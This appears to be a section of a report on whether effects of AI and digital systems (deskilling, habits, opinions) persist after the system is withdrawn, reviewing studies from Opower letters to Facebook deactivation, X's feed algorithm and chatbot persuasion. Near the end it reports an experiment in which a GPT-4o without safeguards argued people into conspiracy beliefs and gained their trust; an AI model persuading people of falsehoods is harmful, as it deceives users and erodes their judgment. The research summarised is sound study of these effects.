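Most people cannot extract a square root by hand, and few of them mind, because they have calculators. One could similarly argue that losing a skill to AI does no harm as long as the AI stays available. Van de Sande and colleagues partly agree. When software reliably takes over one part of a task, doctors practice that part less and can pay more attention to others, such as viewing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

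Outages are the most obvious danger, but on their own they are a weak reason for concern. In the earlier example, users score 15 points above never-exposed workers when the system works and 8 points below them when it is down. Their average score is lower only if the system is down more than 65 percent of the time. With an outage rate of 1 percent, a point lost during an outage would have to matter about 186 times as much as a point gained on a normal day to cancel the benefit. That is possible in a cockpit, where an outage may coincide with an emergency, as Bainbridge feared, but it is hard to believe of a tool that drafts emails.

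Unnoticed errors are a more serious problem because they occur while the system seems to be working. Catching them often takes the same skill as doing the task. Casner's pilots could still fly the plane but had trouble noticing failed instruments. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI, as though they were looking for the software's marks instead of for growths. A doctor who searches this way will miss what the software misses. Responding to the Polish study, one expert told the Science Media Centre that people may not care who finds the cancers if more are found, but that a biased system without proper supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

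It is still unclear how much using AI weakens people's ability to supervise it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* observes that none of the studies it reviews, including those by Bastani, Liu, Budzyń and Strömberg and their colleagues, tested whether people can still check AI output some time after working with it. They measured whether people can do the task themselves. The two abilities probably overlap, but a person who is slow at mental arithmetic may still notice that a bill is ten times too high.

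The objection also assumes that people do better with the tool than they did before they had it. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this advantage is an illusion, because doctors in the comparison groups may also have used AI at other times and become less attentive. In the Polish centers, once AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with it and 22.4 percent without, but they had found them in 28.4 percent before it arrived. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before, and the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 percent could be chance. Still, a reviewer who wants to know what the tool adds should compare its users with people who never had it.

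For students, a skill that AI replaces may also be a step toward skills it does not replace. Liu and colleagues argue that although a calculator can handle fractions, a pupil who never understood them will struggle with algebra. The argument is weaker for adults who have finished learning, though junior employees may need routine work to develop more advanced skills.

Finally, reviewers who approve a system because they can withdraw it later are planning for the possibility that people will lose access. They cannot also dismiss the loss of skill on the ground that the system will always be there. That argument has some force if they expect the system to stay for good, but then they can no longer count withdrawal among their safeguards.

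## Habits: what nudge and deactivation experiments show about lasting effects

A system can also leave people with habits, such as reaching for a phone in every spare minute. The best evidence on whether habits outlast their cause comes from experiments that did not involve AI. Researchers used letters, payments or a break from an app to change people's behavior, then ended the intervention and kept measuring that behavior.

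Many of these interventions were nudges. A nudge alters people's behavior by changing how they see their choices, without forbidding any option or changing prices much. Telling households how much electricity their neighbors use is a nudge, while raising the price of electricity is not.

To test whether a nudge's effect lasts, researchers randomly assign some people to receive the nudge and others never to receive it. Later, they stop nudging a randomly chosen subset of the recipients and continue with the rest. Comparing the people they stopped nudging with those never nudged gives the residual effect. Comparing them with the people still being nudged shows how much the effect depends on continuing. Choosing at random whom to stop nudging matters because people who drop out on their own may be the ones on whom the nudge had little effect.

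### Letters about electricity

*The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) analyzed a test of this kind at Opower, a company that mails "home energy reports" to customers of American utilities. Each letter compares a household's energy use with that of 100 neighbors in similar houses and gives tips for saving energy. The trials covered 234,000 households at three utilities, more than half of which never got a letter. After about two years, Opower stopped writing to 36,000 randomly chosen recipients and continued writing to 71,000. The table shows how many fewer kilowatt-hours of electricity per day the recipients used than the households that never got a letter. An average household used about 30 kilowatt-hours per day.

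| | Upper Midwest | Northwest | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in the second year of letters | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Average saving after the letters stopped | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Saving over the same period if they continued | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Yearly loss of savings after the letters stopped | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

After the letters stopped, the savings faded by 10 to 20 percent a year. If they keep shrinking by the same percentage each year, half will be left after three to six and a half years, but if they shrink by the same amount each year, they will be gone in five to ten. Allcott and Rogers had less than three years of data from after the letters stopped, which is too little to tell which pattern the savings follow.

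Regulators' analysts had usually assumed that the savings would end when the letters stopped. On that assumption, the letters would have saved each household $41 to $63 worth of electricity over four to five years, but they actually saved $100 to $149. A reviewer who counts only *h* × *T* when approving an AI system makes the same mistake by assuming that a harm will end when the system is withdrawn.

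The savings had faded much faster at the start. Households cut their use within days of getting one of the first letters, then slid back. Among those who got a letter every three months, the extra saving would have disappeared in just over three months without another letter. After two years of letters, fading was four to eight times slower. Allcott and Rogers conclude that people gradually build up a "capital stock" of habits or equipment, and that this stock is what lasts. In the stock equation, the drain *d* depends on how long people have been exposed. If the same is true of an AI system, a reviewer who withdraws it from a test group after two months and sees people return to normal has learned little about people who will use it for years.

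### Habits or light bulbs

People who use less electricity a year after Opower's last letter may have learned to switch off the lights. They may also have bought better bulbs, which keep saving electricity even if they never think about it again. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, separated the two effects by looking at homes after the residents moved out. Opower stops sending letters to an address when the household leaves, and the next residents bring their own habits, so any saving that remains must be due to something in the house.

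Brandon and colleagues used 38 Opower experiments from 2008 to 2013 to study nearly 140,000 homes whose residents had moved. Before the move, homes that received letters used 2.1 percent less electricity than homes that did not. After the move, the difference was still 1.1 percent. They therefore attribute 52 percent of the saving to equipment and 48 percent to habits. The standard error is 13 points, so the equipment share could be anywhere from about 26 to 78 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *Do The Effects of Social Nudges Persist?* (2017), put the equipment share at 35 to 55 percent.

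The method fails if people with frugal habits tend to move into homes that once got the letters. Brandon and colleagues could not check this directly because their data identify homes, not people. But buyers rarely know how much electricity a house has used, and the pattern across homes fits the explanation that lasting savings come from changes to the home. No measurable saving survived the move in rented homes, where tenants can seldom replace much. Most of the extra saving survived in homes with electric heating, where sealing a drafty window lowers the electricity bill. Almost no saving remained where residents had moved out after three letters or fewer, which agrees with Allcott and Rogers's finding that lasting change takes time to build.

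The letters continued until people moved, so the half attributed to habit may include things they did only because the letters kept coming. That half is therefore an upper limit on the habits that would have lasted without letters.

Equipment could also explain why the effects of some nudges last and others do not. Brandon and colleagues compiled studies of nudges that tell people what others do. For nudges to save energy or water, an average of 65 percent of the effect remained a year after the nudge ended. For nudges to give to charity, save money, vote or comply with rules such as tax laws, 4 percent remained. Some of these figures are extrapolations from shorter follow-ups, but the gap is large. A household can buy a low-flow shower head once and save water for years, but a voter has to vote again at every election.

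### Paying people to exercise

Paying people to go to the gym is a purer test of habit because it leaves no equipment in the house. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid people to go to a gym a set number of times within a month. Attendance stayed higher after the payments ended, and the increase came entirely from people who had not been regular visitors before. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2015) offered students a similar payment. Attendance again stayed higher at first, but much of the increase had disappeared after the winter vacation. A habit that depends on a weekly routine may not survive a break in that routine, and a follow-up that ended before the vacation would have missed the loss.

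### Four weeks without Facebook

Deactivation experiments, in which researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a set time, are the closest thing to a test of withdrawal for digital products. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61 percent would do it for less than $102. The researchers randomly assigned these users either to a group that received $102 for staying off Facebook or to a control group that received nothing and kept using it. The four weeks ended just after the November 2018 midterm elections. The researchers checked profile pages several times a day and found that more than 90 percent of the paid group complied.

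Leaving Facebook freed an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. They used other social media less than before. They also spent 15 percent less time on news and knew less about recent events, by 0.19 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ). Their political views became less polarized, by 0.16 standard deviations. On policy issues, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was about 8 percent smaller than in the control group. Dislike of the other party did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

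Well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which is 25 to 40 percent of the effect of interventions such as self-help therapy and group training. Comparing heavy and light Facebook users in the same sample suggested a much larger effect of 0.23 standard deviations, perhaps because people who already feel bad spend more time on Facebook.

All these measurements come from the end of the four weeks, so they show the effects of being off Facebook. They do not show whether people caught up on the news after returning, or whether their opinions drifted apart again. Allcott and colleagues did track Facebook use afterwards. About three and a half weeks after the experiment, the paid group reported spending about 22 percent less time on the mobile app than the control group, which averaged 53 minutes a day.

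This number relies heavily on people's own estimates. Among iPhone owners, who could read the time off their phones, the reduction was only 8 percent and not statistically significant. People who had resolved to use Facebook less may have remembered using it less. The researchers' own checks of accounts are more reliable, and they show an effect lasting some weeks. A week after the experiment, 11 percent of the paid group still had their accounts deactivated, compared with 3 percent of the control group. Eight weeks later, the figures were 5 and 2.5 percent.

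It is unclear whether people used Facebook less after the break because the habit had weakened or because they had learned that they were happier without it. About 80 percent of the paid group thought the break had been good for them. The reason matters for predicting later use, because a weakened habit can build up again, whereas what people learned may change their behavior permanently. Either way, when reviewers suspend a system for a month and then restore it, use does not simply return to its earlier level.

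### Habit and self-control

A later experiment, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), measured how fast such an effect fades. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

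At that pace, the remaining effect would halve every four and a half weeks, though two measurements hardly establish a rate. Before the payments began, participants predicted the later reduction quite accurately. This suggests that the payments worked by weakening a habit rather than by teaching participants something new about themselves, which they could hardly have predicted.

Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes people want it more tomorrow. People have a self-control problem if they use something more than they would have chosen in advance. To detect self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants an app that let them set daily limits on their own use, which they mostly could not override immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set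 ones that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day.

Habits multiply the effect of poor self-control. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, let weekly use *u* depend on the habit stock *S*:

u = a + b · S

Here *a* is what people would use without any habit, including whatever they use for lack of self-control, and *b* is how strongly the habit adds to it. With steady use, the stock settles at *u*/*d*, as in the stock equation. Putting this in place of *S* and solving for *u* gives

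u = a / (1 − b/d)

If *b*/*d* is 0.54, each minute added to *a* raises long-run use by about 2.2 minutes. This ratio matches the full model's main result, in which self-control problems account for 22 minutes of use a day before habits take effect and 48 minutes, or 31 percent of use, once habits have built up.

The 48-minute figure is a calculation, however. If limits gradually weakened the habit, their effect on use should have grown over the twelve weeks of the experiment, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues think participants may have lost some motivation, which could have hidden the weakening of the habit. The experiment also took place at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, with volunteers.

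Participants foresaw their habits but did little about them. They knew three weeks in advance that using the apps would soon cost them money. Someone who takes habits into account would cut down early to make the weeks when use cost money easier. Participants' early reduction was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for such a person. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that people who start using a product have weighed the habit they will form, even if they could describe it correctly when asked.

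### When lasting change is the aim

Designers of nudges usually hope that the effects will last. Utilities would like the letters to keep reducing electricity use indefinitely, and a program that pays people to exercise disappoints if they stop when the payments end. Brandon and colleagues advise policymakers on how to make effects last longer, for example by combining an appeal to vote with an offer to receive future ballots by mail. They advise against such methods when policymakers want only a temporary change, as a water company might during a drought.

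Persistence is therefore not bad in itself. A reviewer who counted every lasting change as a harm would have to count households' continued electricity savings as a harm caused by the letters.

Deciding which lasting changes are harmful takes other evidence. One useful test is whether people would have chosen the change in advance. Regular exercise and constant scrolling can both be habits, but people pay for help starting to exercise and accept limits to scroll less. In *Digital Addiction*, participants valued three weeks of access to the limits at a modest $4.20 on average. Courts have also begun to treat some habits as an injury. According to Brookings (2026), the March 2026 decision in K.G.M. v. Meta held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

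Some cases are mixed. The break from Facebook made people less polarized but also less informed, and someone has to decide how to weigh these effects against each other. Even the electricity savings had a cost that earlier evaluations left out, which was the money households spent on bulbs and door seals. Including that cost lowers the net benefit of the letters by 14 to 56 percent, depending on the price of the equipment.

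### What deactivation experiments cannot show

In both social media experiments, everyone had used the apps before, often for years. Their control groups consist of people who go on using them. This makes them different from the electricity trials, whose control groups never received a letter. If Y_current stands for the average outcome among people who still use a system, its total effect splits into two parts:

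Y_current − Y_never = (Y_current − Y_former) + (Y_former − Y_never)

A deactivation experiment measures the first bracket, the part of the effect that stopping undoes. Measuring the second, the residual effect, requires a comparison with people who never used the system.

A small benefit from quitting can mean that a platform is nearly harmless, or that most of its harm is hard to reverse. Suppose current users score 60 on a scale of well-being and people who quit four weeks ago score 61. If people who had never used the platform would also score 61, the platform did little harm and quitting undid all of it. But if they would score 70, the platform lowered its users' well-being by 10 points, and quitting restored only one. A deactivation experiment would find the same one-point gain in both cases.

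Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, uses this difference to defend the view that social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. Critics of that view point out that people who quit in experiments feel only slightly better. Felton replies that the experiments test the effect of quitting, whereas the dispute is about the effect of joining. In Felton's example, Alice starts using social media young and gets used to comparing herself with others. Three weeks off the apps may do little to end this habit, although a few weeks on them may be enough to start it in someone new. Felton does not claim that this happened to most teenagers, only that experiments on quitting cannot rule it out.

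Researchers could run an experiment in which people join a platform. Allcott and colleagues list an earlier Facebook trial of this kind, by Theocharis and Lowe (2016), which examined voting and civic engagement. It involved 197 Greeks without accounts, and those in the treatment group were to sign up for six months. To measure a residual effect, researchers would also have to get the new users to leave, then compare them with those who never joined. Such experiments have become difficult for most social media because adults without an account are few and unusual, and encouraging children to open one would raise ethical problems.

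Longer breaks would help only partly, because the trials would still lack people who never joined. Most trials of quitting last one to three weeks, according to Felton, and the benefits might grow over three years as old habits wear off, or shrink as people get used to life without the apps. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) that six weeks off Facebook before the 2020 US election improved an index of emotional state by only 0.060 standard deviations. Researchers at New York University are planning a trial in more countries after pilots with 894 people, according to CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment*, but it would also lack people who never joined.

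Deactivation experiments also tend to leave out the people who would find it hardest to stop. Nearly two fifths of the Facebook users who received an offer asked for $102 or more to deactivate, so the comparison did not include them. If some of them were strongly attached to Facebook, the results underestimate how hard a forced withdrawal would be.

A trial that takes a few people off a platform does not change their surroundings. Their friends still arrange parties on the app, and a teenager who has never had an account may still suffer from what classmates post. If so, even comparing users with people who never used the platform understates its effect, because it has affected those people too. Felton recommends assigning whole groups, such as schools, and suggests doing the same in studies of widespread access to generative AI. Some users may also be able to leave only together, which a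 trial that assigns people individually cannot show.

### How far this applies to AI assistants

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, and their results vary too much to show how quickly the effects of one would fade. The table compares how much of each effect remained after the intervention ended. The Facebook figure is rough because it compares time later spent on the mobile app with the hour a day that people freed up by leaving Facebook altogether.

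| Behavior | Intervention | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Saving energy or water | Comparison with others | 65% after one year |
| Giving, saving money, voting, complying | Comparison with others | 4% after one year |
| Time on six kinds of phone app | Payment for using them less | 34% in weeks 1–3, 21% in weeks 4–6 |
| Time on Facebook | Payment for a four-week break | About 20% after three to four weeks |

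Phone apps are probably the best guide to the habit of using an assistant, because people use both on the same devices many times a day, often without deciding to. If the comparison holds, the urge to ask a chatbot first would weaken over weeks or months after people lost access to one. But the payments and the break reduced use for only three or four weeks, and the electricity letters show that effects can fade more slowly after longer exposure.

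People who lose access to one product could keep the habit by switching to a rival. People who left Facebook did not switch to other social media, which is encouraging for a reviewer who can withdraw only one product. This may not hold for assistants, because they do work that people still have to finish. Someone with a report due on Friday will be tempted to open another chatbot, as people are in Lambiotte's model.

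The distinction between habits and equipment may be the most useful lesson for offices and schools. A company that adopts an AI assistant may cancel its old software, rewrite its procedures and hire fewer junior staff. These changes remain after the assistant is gone, even if no employee has formed a habit, and training the employees would not fix them. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for dinner recipes has probably changed nothing that lasts. A reviewer can therefore make a first guess about persistence before release by asking what lasting changes people will make to use the system.

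AI developers can also still set up a never-exposed comparison group, which social media researchers mostly no longer can, because nobody has used a new feature before it launches. The developer can offer the feature to randomly chosen schools or workplaces, then switch it off in some of them after a year or two, as Opower did with its letters, and compare those with the ones that never had it.

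## Beliefs: opinions that stay after the feed or the chatbot is gone

Switching a system off for some of its users can also show whether they keep opinions they picked up from it. People mostly notice when they lack a skill. A driver who gets lost without a navigation app, for example, knows that something is missing and may start to practice. But someone whose view of a war has shifted thinks the new view is right and has no reason to want the old one back, so if the shift does not fade by itself, somebody else has to notice it.

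The evidence comes mainly from studies of social media feeds and chatbots. Researchers have turned on or off the algorithms that choose which posts some users see. They have also had people debate with chatbots, then asked them weeks or months later what they believed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The default algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. That summer, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, then asked them about politics. The main sample was 4,965 people.

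Before the experiment, 76 percent of these people used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. Random assignment kept some users of each feed on it and switched the others, which made four groups. The table shows the rounded results for each group.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed on algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
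| Prioritize issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Find the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points toward issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The share who found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points, and views of Ukraine's president became less favorable by 7.4 points. Switching the algorithm off changed each of these measures by no more than about one point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

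The estimated effects of switching on the algorithmic feed are imprecise, because only 1,206 people had started on the chronological feed. For policy priorities, the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the switch moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

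Switching off the algorithmic feed had no visible effect, though the sample was large enough to reveal a full reversal. Among the 3,759 people who had started on that feed, switching it off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, slightly further in the conservative direction. The p-value of 0.45 implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes the roughly −0.12 that a full reversal would have produced.

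The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel about their own party than about the other one). These estimates are precise and close to zero, both for switching the algorithm on and for switching it off. The shift in opinions seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. A review that measured only polarization would therefore have missed the change in what some people thought about the news after seven weeks of the algorithm.

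### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to what people do while it is running. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts from news organizations appeared 58 percent less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27 percent more often. Conservative posts appeared about 20 percent more often in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3 percent more often.

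Some users came across a conservative activist this way and followed the account. The chronological feed also shows posts from accounts a user follows, and switching the algorithm off does not unfollow those accounts. In the experiment, people whose algorithm was switched off were as likely to follow conservative accounts as those who kept it.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the people whose algorithm the researchers had switched on. Gauthier and colleagues found that, by the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. If X had removed the algorithm that day, these users would have kept seeing more conservative posts than before. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because few participants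 installed the software that recorded their feeds.

Like the efficient light bulbs that households bought because of Opower's letters, a list of followed accounts keeps working without habit or effort until someone changes it.

However, the list may not account for the whole effect on opinions. The algorithm raised the share of people following at least one conservative account by only 3.7 points, while it moved views of Zelensky by 7.4, so some people who followed nobody new probably changed their minds too. Gauthier and colleagues write only that the followed accounts help explain the asymmetry. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one researcher's university, the University of St. Gallen, presents them as the explanation.

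### Different people in each comparison

The experiment did not directly test the claim, made in a Nature Asia press summary, that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". The researchers switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, but nobody went through both changes. The first group kept the algorithm until the last survey, and the second had already been using it by choice or by default.

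In the table, former users of the algorithm differ from people who stayed on the chronological feed by 44.3 − 37.8 = 6.5 points for policy priorities and by 2.8 points for the Trump investigations. These differences may not be residual effects of the algorithm. Both groups had chosen their feeds before the experiment, so the differences may only show that people with different politics prefer different feeds.

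Sorting could also produce the asymmetry. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were a little older, more often white and more often college graduates. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who turn an algorithm off may care more about controlling what they read, and may react differently when someone else turns it on. If the default users were people whom the algorithm had hardly influenced, switching it off would change little for them.

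Earlier exposure is another problem for the idea of a lasting effect. Twitter introduced its feed algorithm in 2016 and users had to opt out of it, so many people on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithm before. If one period of exposure changes opinions permanently, their opinions should already have changed, and switching the algorithm back on should have had little further effect. A further effect could still be explained if the algorithm had changed since Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, or if the effect of earlier exposure fades over some years. In the second case, the effect would be slow to fade but not permanent, so it would not be hysteresis.

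The levels in the table fit the idea that the algorithm's effect builds up within weeks and then stays. Seven weeks after their algorithm was switched on, people held roughly the same views as those who had been using it all along. But the two groups had sorted themselves differently, so their similar levels could be a coincidence.

An experiment like the one with Opower's letters would settle the matter. Researchers would switch the algorithm on for randomly chosen users of the chronological feed, switch it off after some months for a random half of them, and keep asking all of them about politics. Until someone does this, lasting influence is a plausible reading of the X experiment, with some direct support from the accounts users followed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the researcher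 Celia Díaz Catalán notes that it is also unknown whether the effect grows or weakens over a longer period.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The X experiment changes how to interpret an older, more famous result. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed, as reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

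The experiment, like a deactivation experiment, measured only the effects that switching off the algorithms reverses, so it does not show that they had no political influence. If years of using the algorithms had already changed people's opinions and the accounts they followed, three months of a chronological feed would not have reversed those changes.

The same limit applies to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which reports a related experiment with 23,377 users. The researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. This is good evidence that such a cut would not reduce polarization within a few months, but weak evidence on whether like-minded content had contributed to polarization in earlier years.

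None of this shows that Meta's algorithms changed opinions. X's algorithm favored conservative posts for both Democrats and Republicans, and an algorithm without such a tilt may have no overall effect on opinions that could persist. The two 2020 results should therefore count as evidence about whether the remedy works, not about whether the algorithms caused harm in the first place.

Leaving a platform altogether also removes the accounts people follow there. Gauthier and colleagues argue that if those accounts preserve the algorithm's influence, a complete break should change opinions even though a change of feed does not. They point out that the 2018 break from Facebook did make people less polarized.

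The larger experiment from 2020 gives the argument little support. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the others $25 to do so for one week. On both platforms, the longer break had no significant effect on affective polarization, on polarization over policy issues or on how legitimate people considered the election. For policy issues, the confidence intervals rule out changes larger than 0.04 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a presidential campaign reaches people through so many channels that leaving one of them makes little difference.

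People who left Facebook were slightly less likely to report voting for Trump. The estimated effect is equivalent to 1.3 percent of Trump's voters switching to Biden. Its direction is consistent with the X experiment, but it missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance to account for the number of outcomes they tested. Related measures, such as how favorably people saw Trump, barely changed.

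A break from Facebook also made people worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.10 standard deviations. Fewer of them believed three false stories, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots, but the effect on the whole set of misinformation questions was not significant.

Allcott and colleagues surveyed everyone again in December, five to seven weeks after the accounts came back, and found no significant effects on polarization, trust in the election or opinions of Trump. They had found none in November either, so the December results do not show how quickly such effects fade. The change in habits did last. Meta's records show that after the break, people spent 23 percent less time on Facebook and 15 percent less on Instagram than the control group, and a difference remained at the end of December. Large and lasting changes in platform use can therefore occur without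 changing people's politics.

### What remains after a conversation with a chatbot

A feed influences people by choosing which of other people's posts they see, while a chatbot can make the argument itself. Chatbot experiments are also better suited to measuring residual effects, because researchers can randomly assign some people to a persuasive conversation and others to an unrelated one, then contact both groups again later. The second group serves as a never-exposed group for that argument.

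The best-known of these experiments tried to correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had the AI model GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with evidence tailored to what each person had said. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. In the first of the two studies, the effect was still there after ten days and after two months.

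In 2026 *Science*, the journal that had published the paper, attached an expression of concern to it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their exclusion rules for participants inconsistently and that a file-merging error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data on 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The drop of about 20 percent and the two-month effect both remained. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the paper's results in two experiments of their own.

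Opinions about policy seem to fade faster. In an earlier experiment led by Kobi Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. One month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each day, it halved about every three weeks. But a single follow-up cannot rule out that most of the effect vanished within days and the rest would last for years.

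*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with newer models, comparing AI with human persuaders who included world debating champions. People rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The debaters moved the ratings by about 8 points and the AI by about 13. Much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

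In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for a charity. In the policy experiment, though, people gave their second rating right after the conversation. If the AI's effect on opinions fades as GPT-4o's did in the earlier experiment, about 5 of the 13 points would remain after a month.

The topics may explain why the correction of conspiracy beliefs lasted better. People often hear arguments about taxes or immigration, which pull them back toward their earlier view. Someone who has learned why a piece of evidence for a faked moon landing is wrong may never hear a rebuttal. But the comparison is loose because the experiments used different models, scales and participants.

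These people each had only one or two short conversations. The effects of Opower's letters faded more slowly after long exposure, but nobody has measured how long opinions last in people who have discussed politics with the same assistant every week for a year.

### Planting a false belief and removing it

Chatbots can strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued either for or against the theory. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o produced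 similar results in a second study.

People who heard the AI argue for the conspiracy rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who heard it argue against the conspiracy. Their trust in AI also rose more. A reviewer relying on user satisfaction would therefore have wrongly favored the AI that promoted the conspiracy.

After the survey, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant was 49 percent sure at the start that the government spreads chemicals from airplanes to control behavior, 99 percent sure after the first conversation, and 10 percent sure after the correction.

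In this case the belief was easy to reverse, because one conversation was enough. But the correction came at once, from people who knew exactly what the chatbot had said and admitted the deception. A company that withdraws a misleading chatbot after a year would need records of the conversations and a way to reach its former users. Some of those users would have forgotten where they picked up the claim.

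We don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled, as ethics required. A planted belief may well last as long as a correction. Both come from the same kind of conversation, in which the model offers many specific claims, and people who cannot tell that a claim is invented have no reason to forget it sooner. But corrections might have one advantage. Arguing against a theory moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7 percent that far, and a belief that someone has abandoned completely may be less likely to return.

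If duration does not distinguish good influence from bad, reviewers have to look at what the system tells people, which they can test before release. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to correct them hardly changed. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

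### Errors copied from an AI system

People can also adopt a system's mistakes even when no one tries to persuade them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had volunteers classify images in a simulated medical diagnosis. Some saw suggestions from an AI that made a systematic error, and they kept making the same error when they later classified images without the AI.

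Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied a similar process in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy before seeing the AI's answer. Over repeated rounds with a biased AI, their first answers became more biased.

Vicente and Matute's experiment comes closer to a test of withdrawal, because the volunteers did the last part without the AI. However, it measured the effect only within the same session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Unlike a radiologist, who would learn from later results that some diagnoses had been wrong, the volunteers had no way to discover their errors. In jobs where people rarely find out whether they were right, such as screening job applications, they have less chance to correct errors they copied from the AI.

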